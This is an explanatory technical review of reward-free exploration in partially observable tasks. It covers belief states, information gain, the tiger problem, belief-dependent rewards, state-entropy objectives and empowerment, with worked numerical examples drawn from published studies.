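# Reward-free exploration in partially observable tasks: can information-seeking replace a designed reward?

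## What does it mean to act without a reward when the state is hidden?

In reward-free exploration, an agent investigates its surroundings without a score for how well it is doing a task. An agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that chooses actions and receives observations in return. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, a person decides which outcomes earn a number called the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Some researchers hold that a person need not design a reward if the agent seeks information instead. The idea suits problems where the agent cannot see everything that matters, because there it must often find something out before it can do anything useful.

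### A robot that senses velocity but not position

Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks*, trained simulated robots to walk without some of their usual sensor readings. In some runs the robots received only velocities, with no coordinates or joint angles. This is realistic because a machine may be able to estimate its speed but not perceive its position.

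The state of such a walking robot is everything about it and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, the angles of its joints and how fast each part is moving. An action is a set of forces at the joints. The observation at each moment contains only velocities, so the state is hidden, because many postures are compatible with the same reading. Memory helps, but how much depends on what is missing. A robot that sensed only positions could recover its velocities by comparing two successive readings. A robot that senses only velocities has to add them up over time from a starting posture it never saw, and small errors accumulate. Han and colleagues found that a standard neural network with memory performed about as well as their own method when velocities were missing, but much worse when it had only velocities.

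The rule by which an agent picks its actions is its policy. Reinforcement learning judges a policy by its return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ that it collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Han and colleagues used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, which makes a reward a hundred steps away count for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

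The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state after an action in the current state. The observation function $P(o_t\mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each observation in a state, and the reward function gives the reward for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

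An agent in a POMDP has reason to gather information even without a specific reward for doing so. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a robot lost in an office building. It may do best to look for a landmark or read a sign before it heads anywhere. They point out that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that provide information, because in general every action does both. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and driving into a wall reveals that the corridor is a dead end. In this classical framework, however, information is valuable only for the extra reward it later brings, whereas in reward-free methods it has value in itself.

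### The belief state

An agent with a hidden state needs some summary of what it has seen and done. The most probable state is a poor summary, since it leaves out how sure the agent is. The POMDP literature uses the belief state $b_t$, a probability distribution over all the states the world might be in. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one after each action and observation:

$$b_t(s_t)=\frac{P(o_t\mid s_t)\int b_{t-1}(x)\,P(s_t\mid x,a_{t-1})\,dx}{P(o_t\mid b_{t-1},a_{t-1})}.$$

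The integral runs over every possible previous state $x$ and predicts the current state by passing the old belief through the transition function. The factor $P(o_t\mid s_t)$ then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers the probability of the others, and the denominator makes the result sum to one. If the states are discrete, a sum replaces the integral.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. A star marks the third square as the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each unmarked square. After it moves east and sees no star, its belief over the four squares, from west to east, is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east again and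 still sees no star, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent observed the same thing after both moves, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so a policy can map beliefs to actions and ignore the history. The exact calculation is impractical for the walking robot, because the state varies continuously in many dimensions and the integral has no workable solution. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the belief state, using a memory of 256 numbers instead of the full distribution. Their robot also lacked the transition and observation functions that the formula requires. An agent without these functions has to learn a world model, which is its own estimate of how states change and what observations they produce.

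### Why people want to avoid designing rewards

A supervisor designs a reward by expressing a goal as a function that returns a number for every situation. For the walking robot, the supervisor might reward forward speed, penalise energy use and falls, and adjust the weights until the gait looks right. Such a reward is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from outside the agent and scores the task. The practice rests on what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call the reward hypothesis, the view that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis doesn't address how hard it is to find the right signal.

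One difficulty is that rewards are often sparse. An agent that earns a point only on reaching a distant place gets zero for everything it tries until it arrives, so it has nothing to learn from. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) judge that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, mostly fails in such conditions. Exploring at random is a weak remedy because, as Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, it can take exponentially long to reach the corner of an environment where the reward lies.

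A supervisor can add intermediate rewards, but each addition is another chance to reward the wrong thing, and an agent with a badly specified reward can settle on inferior behaviour. A robot rewarded only for forward speed might learn to throw itself forward and fall. The right reward can be unclear even for a simple device. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, ask whether a thermostat's controller should earn a reward for turning on the heating only in winter.

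Engineers commonly revise a reward by trial and error, and a conventional algorithm has to collect new experience after each revision. Jin and colleagues identify this as a serious waste of data. A new task also requires a new reward, and Aubret and colleagues add that behaviour learned for an earlier task seldom carries over.

### Measuring information

An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own model or experience, such as how much it has just learned. To make "how much" exact, researchers borrow from information theory. The entropy of an unknown quantity $X$ measures how uncertain it is:

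$$H(X)=-\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx.$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. In the four-square example, the agent's belief has an entropy of 1.58 bits at the start, 1.37 after the first move and 1.08 after the second.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ departs from another, $p$:

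$$D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if $q$ and $p$ trade places.

Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty that the agent expects from an observation it has not yet made. For an action $a_t$ and the hidden state that follows it,

$$IG(b_t,a_t)=H(s_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\big[H(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},b_t,a_t)\big],$$

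which equals the expected KL divergence between the belief after the observation and the prediction before it:

$$IG(b_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\Big[D_{KL}\big[P(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},b_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(s_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t)\big]\Big].$$

If the agent first moves east, its prediction of where it will land has an entropy of 1.83 bits, including the uncertainty added by the unreliable move. With probability 1/3 it will see the star and know its position exactly. With probability 2/3 it will see a blank square and be left with 1.37 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.91 bits, so the information gain is 0.92 bits. A move west has the same gain. Both gains would be unchanged if the star marked a pit, because the formula includes the probability of seeing the star but not whether anyone wants the agent there.

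For continuous states, entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be negative, whereas information gain is the same in metres and centimetres. The walking robot needs state information if it is unsure how its legs are positioned now. If it is unsure how slippery floors are in general, it needs parameter information, which is knowledge of the fixed rules of its world. The formula above covers state information, and replacing $s_{t+1}$ with the unknown rules gives the parameter version.

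### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Researchers attach the label "reward-free" to three different arrangements, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call exploration reward-free when extrinsic reward does not influence the choice of actions. Their definition covers both agents that move at random and agents that follow an intrinsic reward. Many reinforcement learning agents maximise a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward, so a designer can make their exploration reward-free by setting the extrinsic weight to zero. The definition does not refer to a task, so a robot could meet it without ever taking a step.

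In reward-free reinforcement learning, as Jin and colleagues define it, the agent first gathers data for a number of episodes with no reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the data alone. The reward may be any function, including one that an adversary picks to expose gaps in the data. The supervisor doesn't have to collect new data for each reward function, but someone still has to write each one. Jin and colleagues assume that the agent sees the true state, but the walking robot doesn't see its true state.

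Active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats perception and action as inference in one probabilistic model, replaces the reward with a preference prior, a probability distribution over observations that makes the wanted ones likely. For the robot, it might give high probability to readings of steady forward motion. A supervisor who can assign a utility $U(o)$ to each observation can convert it to a preference prior by setting $P(o)$ proportional to $e^{U(o)}$, and can convert back by taking the logarithm. In their 2019 comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning, Sajid and colleagues concede that the distinction between reward and preference is in one sense false. They do see a difference in behaviour, because a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution visits states in proportion to how strongly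 it prefers the observations they produce.

Writing a preference prior therefore still specifies a task, even though the prior is part of the agent. Aubret and colleagues similarly class hunger as an internal but extrinsic motivation.

An agent can also form its own preferences. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) used FrozenLake, a grid of ice where an agent ordinarily earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for moving into a hole. They removed these rewards and let the agent build up a preference for whatever states it had met. While the lake stayed the same, the agent gradually settled into one small part of it. It had acquired a goal that the supervisor had not specified and that nothing linked to the goal on the map.

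### What would count as replacing a reward

Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2022), in *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning*, extend information-seeking to hidden, continuous states like those of the walking robot. Their agent maximises a weighted sum of extrinsic reward, information gain about the hidden state, and a bonus for varied action. In the reward-free setting, they set the weight on information gain to one and the other two weights to zero, so the agent acts on an internal reward alone. They write in the abstract that the method can solve reward-free problems, "rendering explicit task reward design by an external supervisor optional". They tested it on simulated walking and running robots, some of which sensed only velocities.

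The reward should count as optional if the agent can succeed without it on a task the supervisor had in mind, measured by a criterion the agent had no access to. A large information gain would prove little, since the agent was maximising it. A supervisor who wants a robot to walk could instead record how far it travels without falling, and keep that record out of everything the robot learns from. If the robot walks well by this measure, information-seeking has replaced the reward.

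The standard needs a task because an agent can learn a great deal that serves no purpose. A robot lying on its back, for example, might learn precisely how each of its joints responds. The standard also needs the separation because a score can influence an agent that is not trying to maximise it. Han and colleagues included the latest reward in the observation from which their network infers the hidden state. An information-seeking agent with the same input would also be learning about the supervisor's score. The supervisor can also introduce the score when choosing between agents. Someone who trains twenty curious robots with different settings and keeps the one that walks has indirectly used distance as a reward.

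By the same standard, reward-free reinforcement learning still needs a reward, because the agent cannot plan until the supervisor supplies one. A preference prior written by the supervisor does not meet the standard either, because it gives the agent the supervisor's criterion in another form.

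## How does seeking information lead to action?

An agent can score every action by information gain and choose among them just as it would with a reward. Its behavior then depends on details that the phrase "seek information" leaves unspecified. The two-door tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate POMDPs, is small enough to work out in full.

### The tiger problem

The agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

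The hidden state is the tiger's position, so the belief state reduces to one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5, which is one bit of entropy. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule raises the number to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.97,$$

whereas a sound from the right cancels the first and returns the belief to 0.5. All that matters is the lead, meaning how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

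| Lead | Probability of the likelier side | Entropy (bits) | Gain from listening again (bits) | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.39 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.21 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.01 | +9.4 |

The first listen reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.61 bits whichever side the sound comes from, a gain of 0.39 bits. The second listen agrees with the first with probability 0.745, which leaves 0.20 bits. If it disagrees, the entropy returns to 1 bit. The average entropy after the second listen is therefore 0.40 bits, a further gain of 0.21 bits.

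With a lead of one, listening again is still better than opening a door, even though it reduces the reward by 1. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal long-run policy, which is to listen until the lead reaches two and then open the door on the other side. This requires listening 2.7 times per door on average and yields a reward of about 1.1 per action.

### Two agents that seek information

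Now suppose the supervisor removes these rewards, and the agent's reward at each step is its information gain instead. Repeated listening yields less and less information. Opening a door yields none at that step, because the sound the agent then hears is unrelated to the tiger's new position. But it restores a full bit of uncertainty, which later listens can remove. An agent that opens a door after every listen gains an average of 0.195 bits per action. Waiting for a lead of two raises the average to 0.218, and waiting for a lead of three lowers it to 0.182. The best policy is therefore to listen until the lead is two and then open a door.

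This is exactly when the optimal policy for the task opens a door, but the information-seeking agent has no reason to prefer the safe one, because opening either door places the tiger at random again. If the agent picks a door at random, it loses an average of 45 per opening, or about 13 per action including the penalty for listening.

Even the match in timing is a coincidence, because it disappears when listening is less reliable. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the reliability of listening to 0.65, the optimal policy opened a door only after hearing the tiger on one side five more times than on the other. An agent rewarded for information gain is calculated to open a door at a lead of three, since by then it can learn more per action by locating a newly placed tiger than by continuing to listen for the old one.

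A second agent is rewarded more when the entropy of its belief is lower. Listening lowers the entropy on average, while opening a door would raise it to its maximum of one bit, so this agent listens forever. Under the original rewards, it loses 1 per action, and it never finds out what is behind either door. Like the first agent, it seeks information about the tiger but does not do the task.

The choice between them can hide in a formula. The definition of information gain given earlier compares the belief after an observation with the agent's prediction for the same moment, which already allows for the reshuffle. Opening a door therefore costs nothing. Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts (2025), in *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference*, describe another common reward, the drop in entropy from one belief to the next. With this version, opening a door at a lead of two costs 0.8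 bits. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big]=H(b_0)-H(b_T).$$

No policy can gain more than one bit in total, no matter how many doors it opens, so this agent also does best to keep listening. The two formulas are easy to confuse because they agree whenever an action does not change the hidden state, and listening does not change it.

### Information about the state and about the rules

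The tiger agent knows how reliable its hearing is and what happens when it opens a door, so it learns only state information. If it did not know that its hearing was reliable with probability 0.85, it could also seek parameter information. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) simulated the two motives separately in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*. Their agent, a rat in a T-shaped maze, scores plans by expected free energy, which combines both kinds of information with a preference for food. The simulations therefore show what seeking information adds to a goal, but not whether it can replace one.

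In one task, the left arm of the maze always holds a small reward and the right arm sometimes holds a large one, but the rat does not know how often. When the true probability of the large reward was 0.5, the rat mostly chose the risky arm for the first ten of 32 trials, then settled on the safe arm once it was confident of the odds. When the probability was 0.75, it kept choosing the risky arm. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then removed parameter information from the score. With little randomness in its choices, the rat stayed with the safe arm and was very unlikely to discover that the risky arm was better.

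In another task, the rat knows that the risky arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 or 0.25, but not which. Before choosing an arm, it can visit a cue that shows the current probability. When the probability changed randomly between trials, the rat visited the cue first almost every time. When the probability stayed the same, the rat stopped visiting the cue after about a third of the trials. Without state information in its score, the rat ignored the cue and took the safe arm.

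The researchers also compared agents that had only one of the two motives. An agent that sought only state information always chose the safe arm in the first task, because there was no hidden state to discover and its score penalised ambiguous outcomes. An agent that sought only parameter information did badly when the answer behind the cue kept changing, since nothing it learned on one trial helped on the next. Both agents did well when the answer was stable.

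Parameter information eventually runs out. The rat learns the odds by counting outcomes, and when the counts are large, one more outcome barely changes its estimate. State information can also run out if the state never changes, as the stable cue shows, but an unpredictable world keeps producing more. An agent that can disturb the world, like the one that opens doors, can produce more for itself. A robot that seeks state information may therefore never stop seeking it, while one that seeks only parameter information will end up with little reason to prefer one action to another, whether or not it has learned anything useful by then.

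In these simulations, the value of information is added to the value of food, so it does not depend on how much food is at stake. The rat's preference for an informative option was the same when both options offered one pellet as when both offered ten. In an experiment that Schwartenbeck and colleagues discuss, however, monkeys cared more about learning the outcome of a gamble early when it involved more water. The simulation matched this behavior only after the researchers made its choices less random as the amounts grew. With an additive bonus, a bit of information is worth the same whether it concerns something trivial or vital, just as the door-opening agent treats both doors as equal.

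### Rewards defined on beliefs

The reward in an ordinary POMDP depends on the state and the action. Its expected value is an average over the belief:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a).$$

In the tiger problem this average is a straight line between certainty that the tiger is on the left and certainty that it is on the right. A straight line cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle, so no reward of this kind can express the aim of being certain, whichever side the tiger is on. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, removed the restriction. In their ρPOMDP, $\rho(b,a)$ can be any function of the belief and the action. One of their examples is negative entropy, shifted so that complete ignorance earns zero:

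$$\rho_{\text{ent}}(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. For the tiger it gives 0 at the start, 0.39 at a lead of one and 0.80 at a lead of two.

Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-posed problem needs only ordinary rewards. Medical diagnosis, for example, fits an ordinary POMDP if the agent is rewarded for a correct final guess. They answer that designers sometimes separate finding things out from using what they find. People who set up surveillance of an area may not know what to expect there or how they will respond. An agent can also locate a hidden object without seeing it, by ruling out every other place, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect that success.

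The answer is convincing for surveillance, where the task is to gather information. It does not help with the tiger problem, where the tiger's position matters only for choosing a door. Even in tasks like surveillance, the supervisor has still chosen what the agent should know about.

Belief-based rewards are harder to plan with. Standard POMDP planners rely on the best achievable future reward being a convex function of the belief, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. They represent this function as the upper surface of a set of flat planes. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if the belief-based reward is convex, the best achievable future reward is convex too. A planner can therefore approximate the curved reward with planes that touch it at selected beliefs. The slope of negative entropy becomes infinite at certainty, but they proved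 that the approximation error is still bounded and shrinks as the planner adds planes.

Their method assumes a finite number of states. With continuous states, a planner usually represents the belief by a set of sampled states called particles. Common estimates of entropy compare every particle with every other, so doubling the number of particles takes about four times the computation. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) reduced this computation by orders of magnitude. Its planner simulates possible futures, adds particles to the beliefs it reaches repeatedly, and updates its last entropy estimate for each new particle instead of recalculating it from scratch. The planner must still be given the transition and observation functions in advance.

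### Rewarding correct predictions

An agent can avoid computing a belief if it earns a reward for guessing the hidden quantity correctly. Good guesses require good information, so the reward favours actions that provide it. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, trained neural networks in a similar way. Their agents uncovered an image a few pixels at a time and were rewarded for how much each choice improved the network's prediction of the whole image. The agents also earned a reward for the actual task, such as recognising a digit. The image did not change while the agent looked at it, so the problem of the reshuffled tiger did not arise.

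Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, worked out how closely such a reward tracks entropy. Let the agent earn 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If it guesses the most probable of $n$ possibilities, its expected reward is $\max_i b_i$. As a function of the belief, this consists of flat planes, one for each possible guess. Subtracting the constant $\log(e+n-1)$ moves every plane down until it just touches the curve of negative entropy. The constant is the same for all actions, so it has no effect on which action is best. The gap between the curve and the planes is never negative, and it satisfies

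$$-H(b)-\Big[\max_i b_i-\log(e+n-1)\Big]\le -1+\log(e+n-1),$$

with natural logarithms.

For two possibilities, the bound is 0.31 nats, and entropy can be at most 0.69. For 2,500 possibilities, it is 6.8 nats out of a maximum of 7.8, so it guarantees very little. The tiger problem shows what a prediction reward can miss. After one listen, the agent guesses the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. After a second listen, the probability is still 0.85, because a sound that agrees with the first does not change the guess, and one that disagrees makes both positions equally likely. The second listen gains 0.21 bits of information but does not increase the prediction reward. A third would raise the accuracy to 0.94, so an agent rewarded only for prediction has to plan at least two listens ahead to value the second.

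Satsangi and colleagues point out that a designer can shrink the gap by offering more kinds of guess. For example, the agent could abstain for a fixed reward when it is very unsure. Each extra option adds planes that touch the entropy curve in new places.

Deep anticipatory networks apply this idea with two neural networks. One chooses where to look, and the other predicts the hidden quantity from everything observed so far. The first network receives a reward of 1 whenever the second predicts correctly. In a test with recorded movements of people in a shopping mall, the system picked one of ten cameras at each step and predicted which of 2,500 cells a person was in. It did better than choosing cameras at random and better than a network with a hand-designed reward for picking a camera that showed the person, even though that network was credited with a correct prediction whenever the person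 was in view. A particle filter, which explicitly computes an approximate belief, reached less than half of the system's score with 1,500 particles.

Here, a reward for knowing outperformed a reward designed for the same task. But the task itself was to locate someone, and the system needed the true positions during training to score its predictions. Training the velocity-sensing robot this way would require recording its actual posture. The prediction reward also favors low entropy rather than the kind of information gain that leads an agent to open doors. Opening a door would reduce the accuracy of the next guess to one half, so an agent that earns 1 for every correct guess would keep listening.

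### Gathering information on the way to a goal

In the planner of Walraven and colleagues, the goal of learning one particular fact can produce a sensible sequence of actions. In their main experiment, an agent must find out whether pipe A is leaking and reach a destination before a deadline. From the inspection point, a leak in pipe B looks the same as a leak in pipe A. The agent can rule out pipe B by first going to switch off a pump. This does not reveal whether pipe A leaks, but it makes a later inspection informative.

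Their agent uses active inference, and they found that the standard expected free energy did not let them state directly that it should reduce uncertainty about the leak. They added a term based on an imaginary action in which the agent announces its conclusion. If $c$ is the strength of its preference for being right and $i$ the strength of its preference for being wrong, the term is

$$\min_l\big[-P(l)\ln c-(1-P(l))\ln i\big]=-\ln i-\ln\!\Big(\frac{c}{i}\Big)\max_l P(l),\qquad c\ge i,$$

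where $l$ runs over the possible conclusions. Apart from constants, this is the prediction reward of Satsangi and colleagues. It depends only on the probability of the best guess, and it vanishes as an incentive when $c$ and $i$ are equal.

Across 100 runs with a short route to the destination, the agent always arrived in time and removed all uncertainty about the leak, as did a comparison planner that earned a large reward for arriving with low uncertainty. When only a long route was open, there was no time for an accurate inspection, and final entropy averaged 0.15 for the agent and 0.49 for the planner. This difference may be partly due to the comparison's design, because the planner was rewarded for getting its uncertainty below a threshold but not for getting closer to it. In another experiment, where an agent had to identify the condition of a rock, a planner with an ordinary entropy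 reward and the active inference agent at its strongest setting both removed all the uncertainty.

Walraven and colleagues told the agent which pipe mattered and where it had to end up. If the agent had sought information about every unknown equally, it might have spent its time on pipe B.

Designers can handle unknown rules in the same way as an unknown leak. Ho, Jamgochian and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning*, treat each unknown parameter as another part of the hidden state. In one of their tests, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart without knowing the pole's mass. Its reward combines the cost of the movement with the remaining uncertainty about the mass:

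$$R(b,a)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim b}\big[C(x,a)\big]-\lambda H(b_\theta),$$

where $x$ is the position and motion of the cart and pole, $C$ is the cost, $b_\theta$ is the belief about the mass, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The planner can also allow for a parameter that drifts or suddenly changes. Uncertainty about the parameter then grows back between observations, so parameter information no longer runs out.

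Ho and colleagues ran 150 simulations of each version of the cart and of an aircraft in steady flight, with full and with partial observations. Their controller met its control objective better than every method they compared it with. Overall, it learned the parameters about as well as a conventional controller that updated its estimates while pursuing the goal, which suggests that trying to balance a pole also reveals a good deal about its mass. Their controller did learn the parameters better on the fully observed cart and the partially observed aircraft.

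## What other reward-free objectives are there when the state is hidden?

Instead of seeking information, an agent without a reward can try to visit every state, keep its options open, or make its surroundings predictable. These aims can conflict, and each is harder to measure when the state is hidden.

### Visiting every state

State-entropy maximisation, which Elad Hazan and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over the states. If $d(s)$ is the fraction of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, it maximises

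$$H(S)=-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s).$$

This entropy describes where the agent goes, whereas the entropy of a belief describes how uncertain the agent is about the state. An agent that always knows its exact position can still have high state entropy if it keeps moving.

In *How to Explore with Belief* (2024), Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues consider a rescue robot that must cover unknown ground to find an injured person. The robot receives camera images but does not know its own position. If it tries to maximise the entropy of its images, it can do so by standing still and pointing the camera in every direction.

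Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, worked out how far the entropy of observations, $H(X)$, can depart from the entropy of states. Let $H(X\mid S)$ be the average entropy of an observation when the state is known, which measures the noise in the sensor. They proved that

$$H(S)\ge H(X)-H(X\mid S).$$

The bound follows from the identity $H(S)=H(X)-H(X\mid S)+H(S\mid X)$, where $H(S\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the state that remains after a single observation. Noise can therefore make observation entropy higher than state entropy, and ambiguous observations can make it lower.

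Suppose a robot moves among four cells. One sensor gives each of four readings equally often in the first cell, which is foggy, and identifies the other three cells correctly. Another sensor shows only whether the robot is in the left or right half.

| Sensor | Behaviour | Observation entropy (bits) | State entropy (bits) | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy cell | Stays in the fog | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
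| Foggy cell | Visits all cells evenly | 1.82 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Left or right | Alternates between the two middle cells | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Left or right | Visits all cells evenly | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |

A robot that maximises observation entropy would stay in the fog forever, because no other behaviour reaches 2 bits. With the left–right sensor, it would gain nothing by visiting four cells instead of two.

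Zamboni and colleagues also give an upper bound on $H(S)-H(X)$, the logarithm of the largest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities (the most that the matrix can stretch a vector). This bound does not hold in general. If all four cells produce the same reading and the robot visits them equally often, the difference is 2 bits, but the bound is 1 bit. The proof reaches the bound by letting the agent spend nearly all its time in one state, which leaves almost no state entropy.

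If the designer knows how the sensor behaves, they can also penalize the agent for ambiguous readings. The derivation of this penalty uses the upper bound where it needs a lower one, so it is a heuristic without a guarantee. It still helped in a simulated grid where one block of cells gave almost random readings and another gave reliable ones. The agent spent more time where its readings were reliable, and its state entropy came closer to that of an agent that saw the true state. In a grid with noisier readings overall, agents with and without the penalty both fell well short of the agent that saw the true state.

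### Exploring by belief

An agent with a belief state can use it to define a better objective than counting observations. *How to Explore with Belief* samples one state from the agent's belief at each step and uses the entropy of the sampled states over an episode, $H(\tilde S)$, as the objective. If the agent always knows its state, the sampled states are the ones it visited.

Zamboni and colleagues optimise this score with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average score. Their policy stores a weight $\theta(s,a)$ for every state and action, and averages the weights over the belief:

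$$\pi_\theta(a\mid b)=\sum_s b(s)\,\theta(s,a).$$

The agent runs a batch of episodes, scores each one, and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[H(\tilde S)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid b_t)\Big].$$

The table of weights stays manageable because it has one entry per state and action, whereas a policy that depended on the whole history of observations could need exponentially many entries.

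But an agent can also raise this score by becoming less sure where it is, which Zamboni and colleagues call the hallucination problem. Suppose the robot stays in one of the four cells, but its sensor is useless and it assigns probability 1/4 to each cell. The objective draws a separate state from this belief at every step, so over a long episode the drawn states have an entropy close to 2 bits, while the true state entropy is zero. This happens even if the robot knows that it has not moved.

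They address this by subtracting $\rho\sum_t H(b_t)$, which penalises uncertainty at each step. A large weight $\rho$ would turn the objective into the low-entropy reward that makes the tiger agent listen forever.

The tests used grids of 25 and 36 cells. Depending on the test, the agent received a noisy reading of its position, the number of the room it was in, or only which side of the grid it was on. When movement was reliable and the readings were only slightly noisy, maximising observation entropy worked as well as the belief-based objectives. With worse sensors, it achieved less true state entropy, and the belief-based objectives did much better. The penalised version always learned faster or finished higher than the unpenalised one.

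The agents in these tests used exact beliefs, sometimes with artificial noise added, so the results do not cover agents that must learn a world model as they explore. When a simulator provides the true state during training, a designer can reward state entropy directly, and this usually gave the best results.

### Keeping options open

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ the state that results. The empowerment of state $s$ is

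$$C(s)=\max_{p(A)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big],$$

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. The formula takes the variety of outcomes and subtracts the part that the actions do not control. If four actions lead reliably to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits. If the outcome is random whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero, so fog alone is worth nothing to this agent.

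In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) computed empowerment over three steps for a simulated taxi on a 5×5 grid. In the states they plotted, it ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. It was high in the centre and low in the corners, where walls block some moves. It also rose near a waiting passenger, because the taxi could then change something besides its own position. Picking up the passenger is a step in the taxi's job, although the calculation included no reward for it.

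Jung and colleagues extended the method for computing empowerment to continuous states by learning the transition function from experience and approximating the integrals with random samples. In pole balancing, an agent that seeks empowerment keeps the pole upright because it has little control over a fallen one. The designer still has to decide how finely to distinguish outcomes. In a continuous system without noise, every action leads to a slightly different state, so every state has the maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues added a little noise to avoid this.

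The maximum occupancy principle treats varied behaviour as the goal itself. Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this reverses the usual view that curiosity serves reward. The agent seeks food and safety so that it can stay alive and explore more. It may therefore accept less variety now to have more later.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to hidden states. Their agent sees part of the state, $s$, and has a belief $b$ about the rest. The objective can include the entropy of future states and beliefs, but in their simulations it counted only the entropy of future actions. The value of a situation is then

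$$V(s,b)=\ln\sum_a\exp\Big[\gamma\sum_{s',b'}P(s',b'\mid s,b,a)\,V(s',b')\Big].$$

A dead agent has only one available action, to stay where it is, so being dead has a value of zero and the agent avoids it.

In one simulation, a maximum-occupancy agent moves around a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent must visit a corner to find out whether any is there. Each step uses one unit of energy, food restores 15, and the agent can hold at most 30. The agent wandered widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed more directly for food when it had less. It received no reward for knowing where the food was, so this information was useful only for staying alive.

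The agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time on a food source. An active inference agent with a similar lifespan and similarly varied actions made 3.8 trips per thousand steps and spent 41% of its time on a food source. An empowerment agent stayed near one source. It planned only five steps ahead, and the other source was eight steps away.

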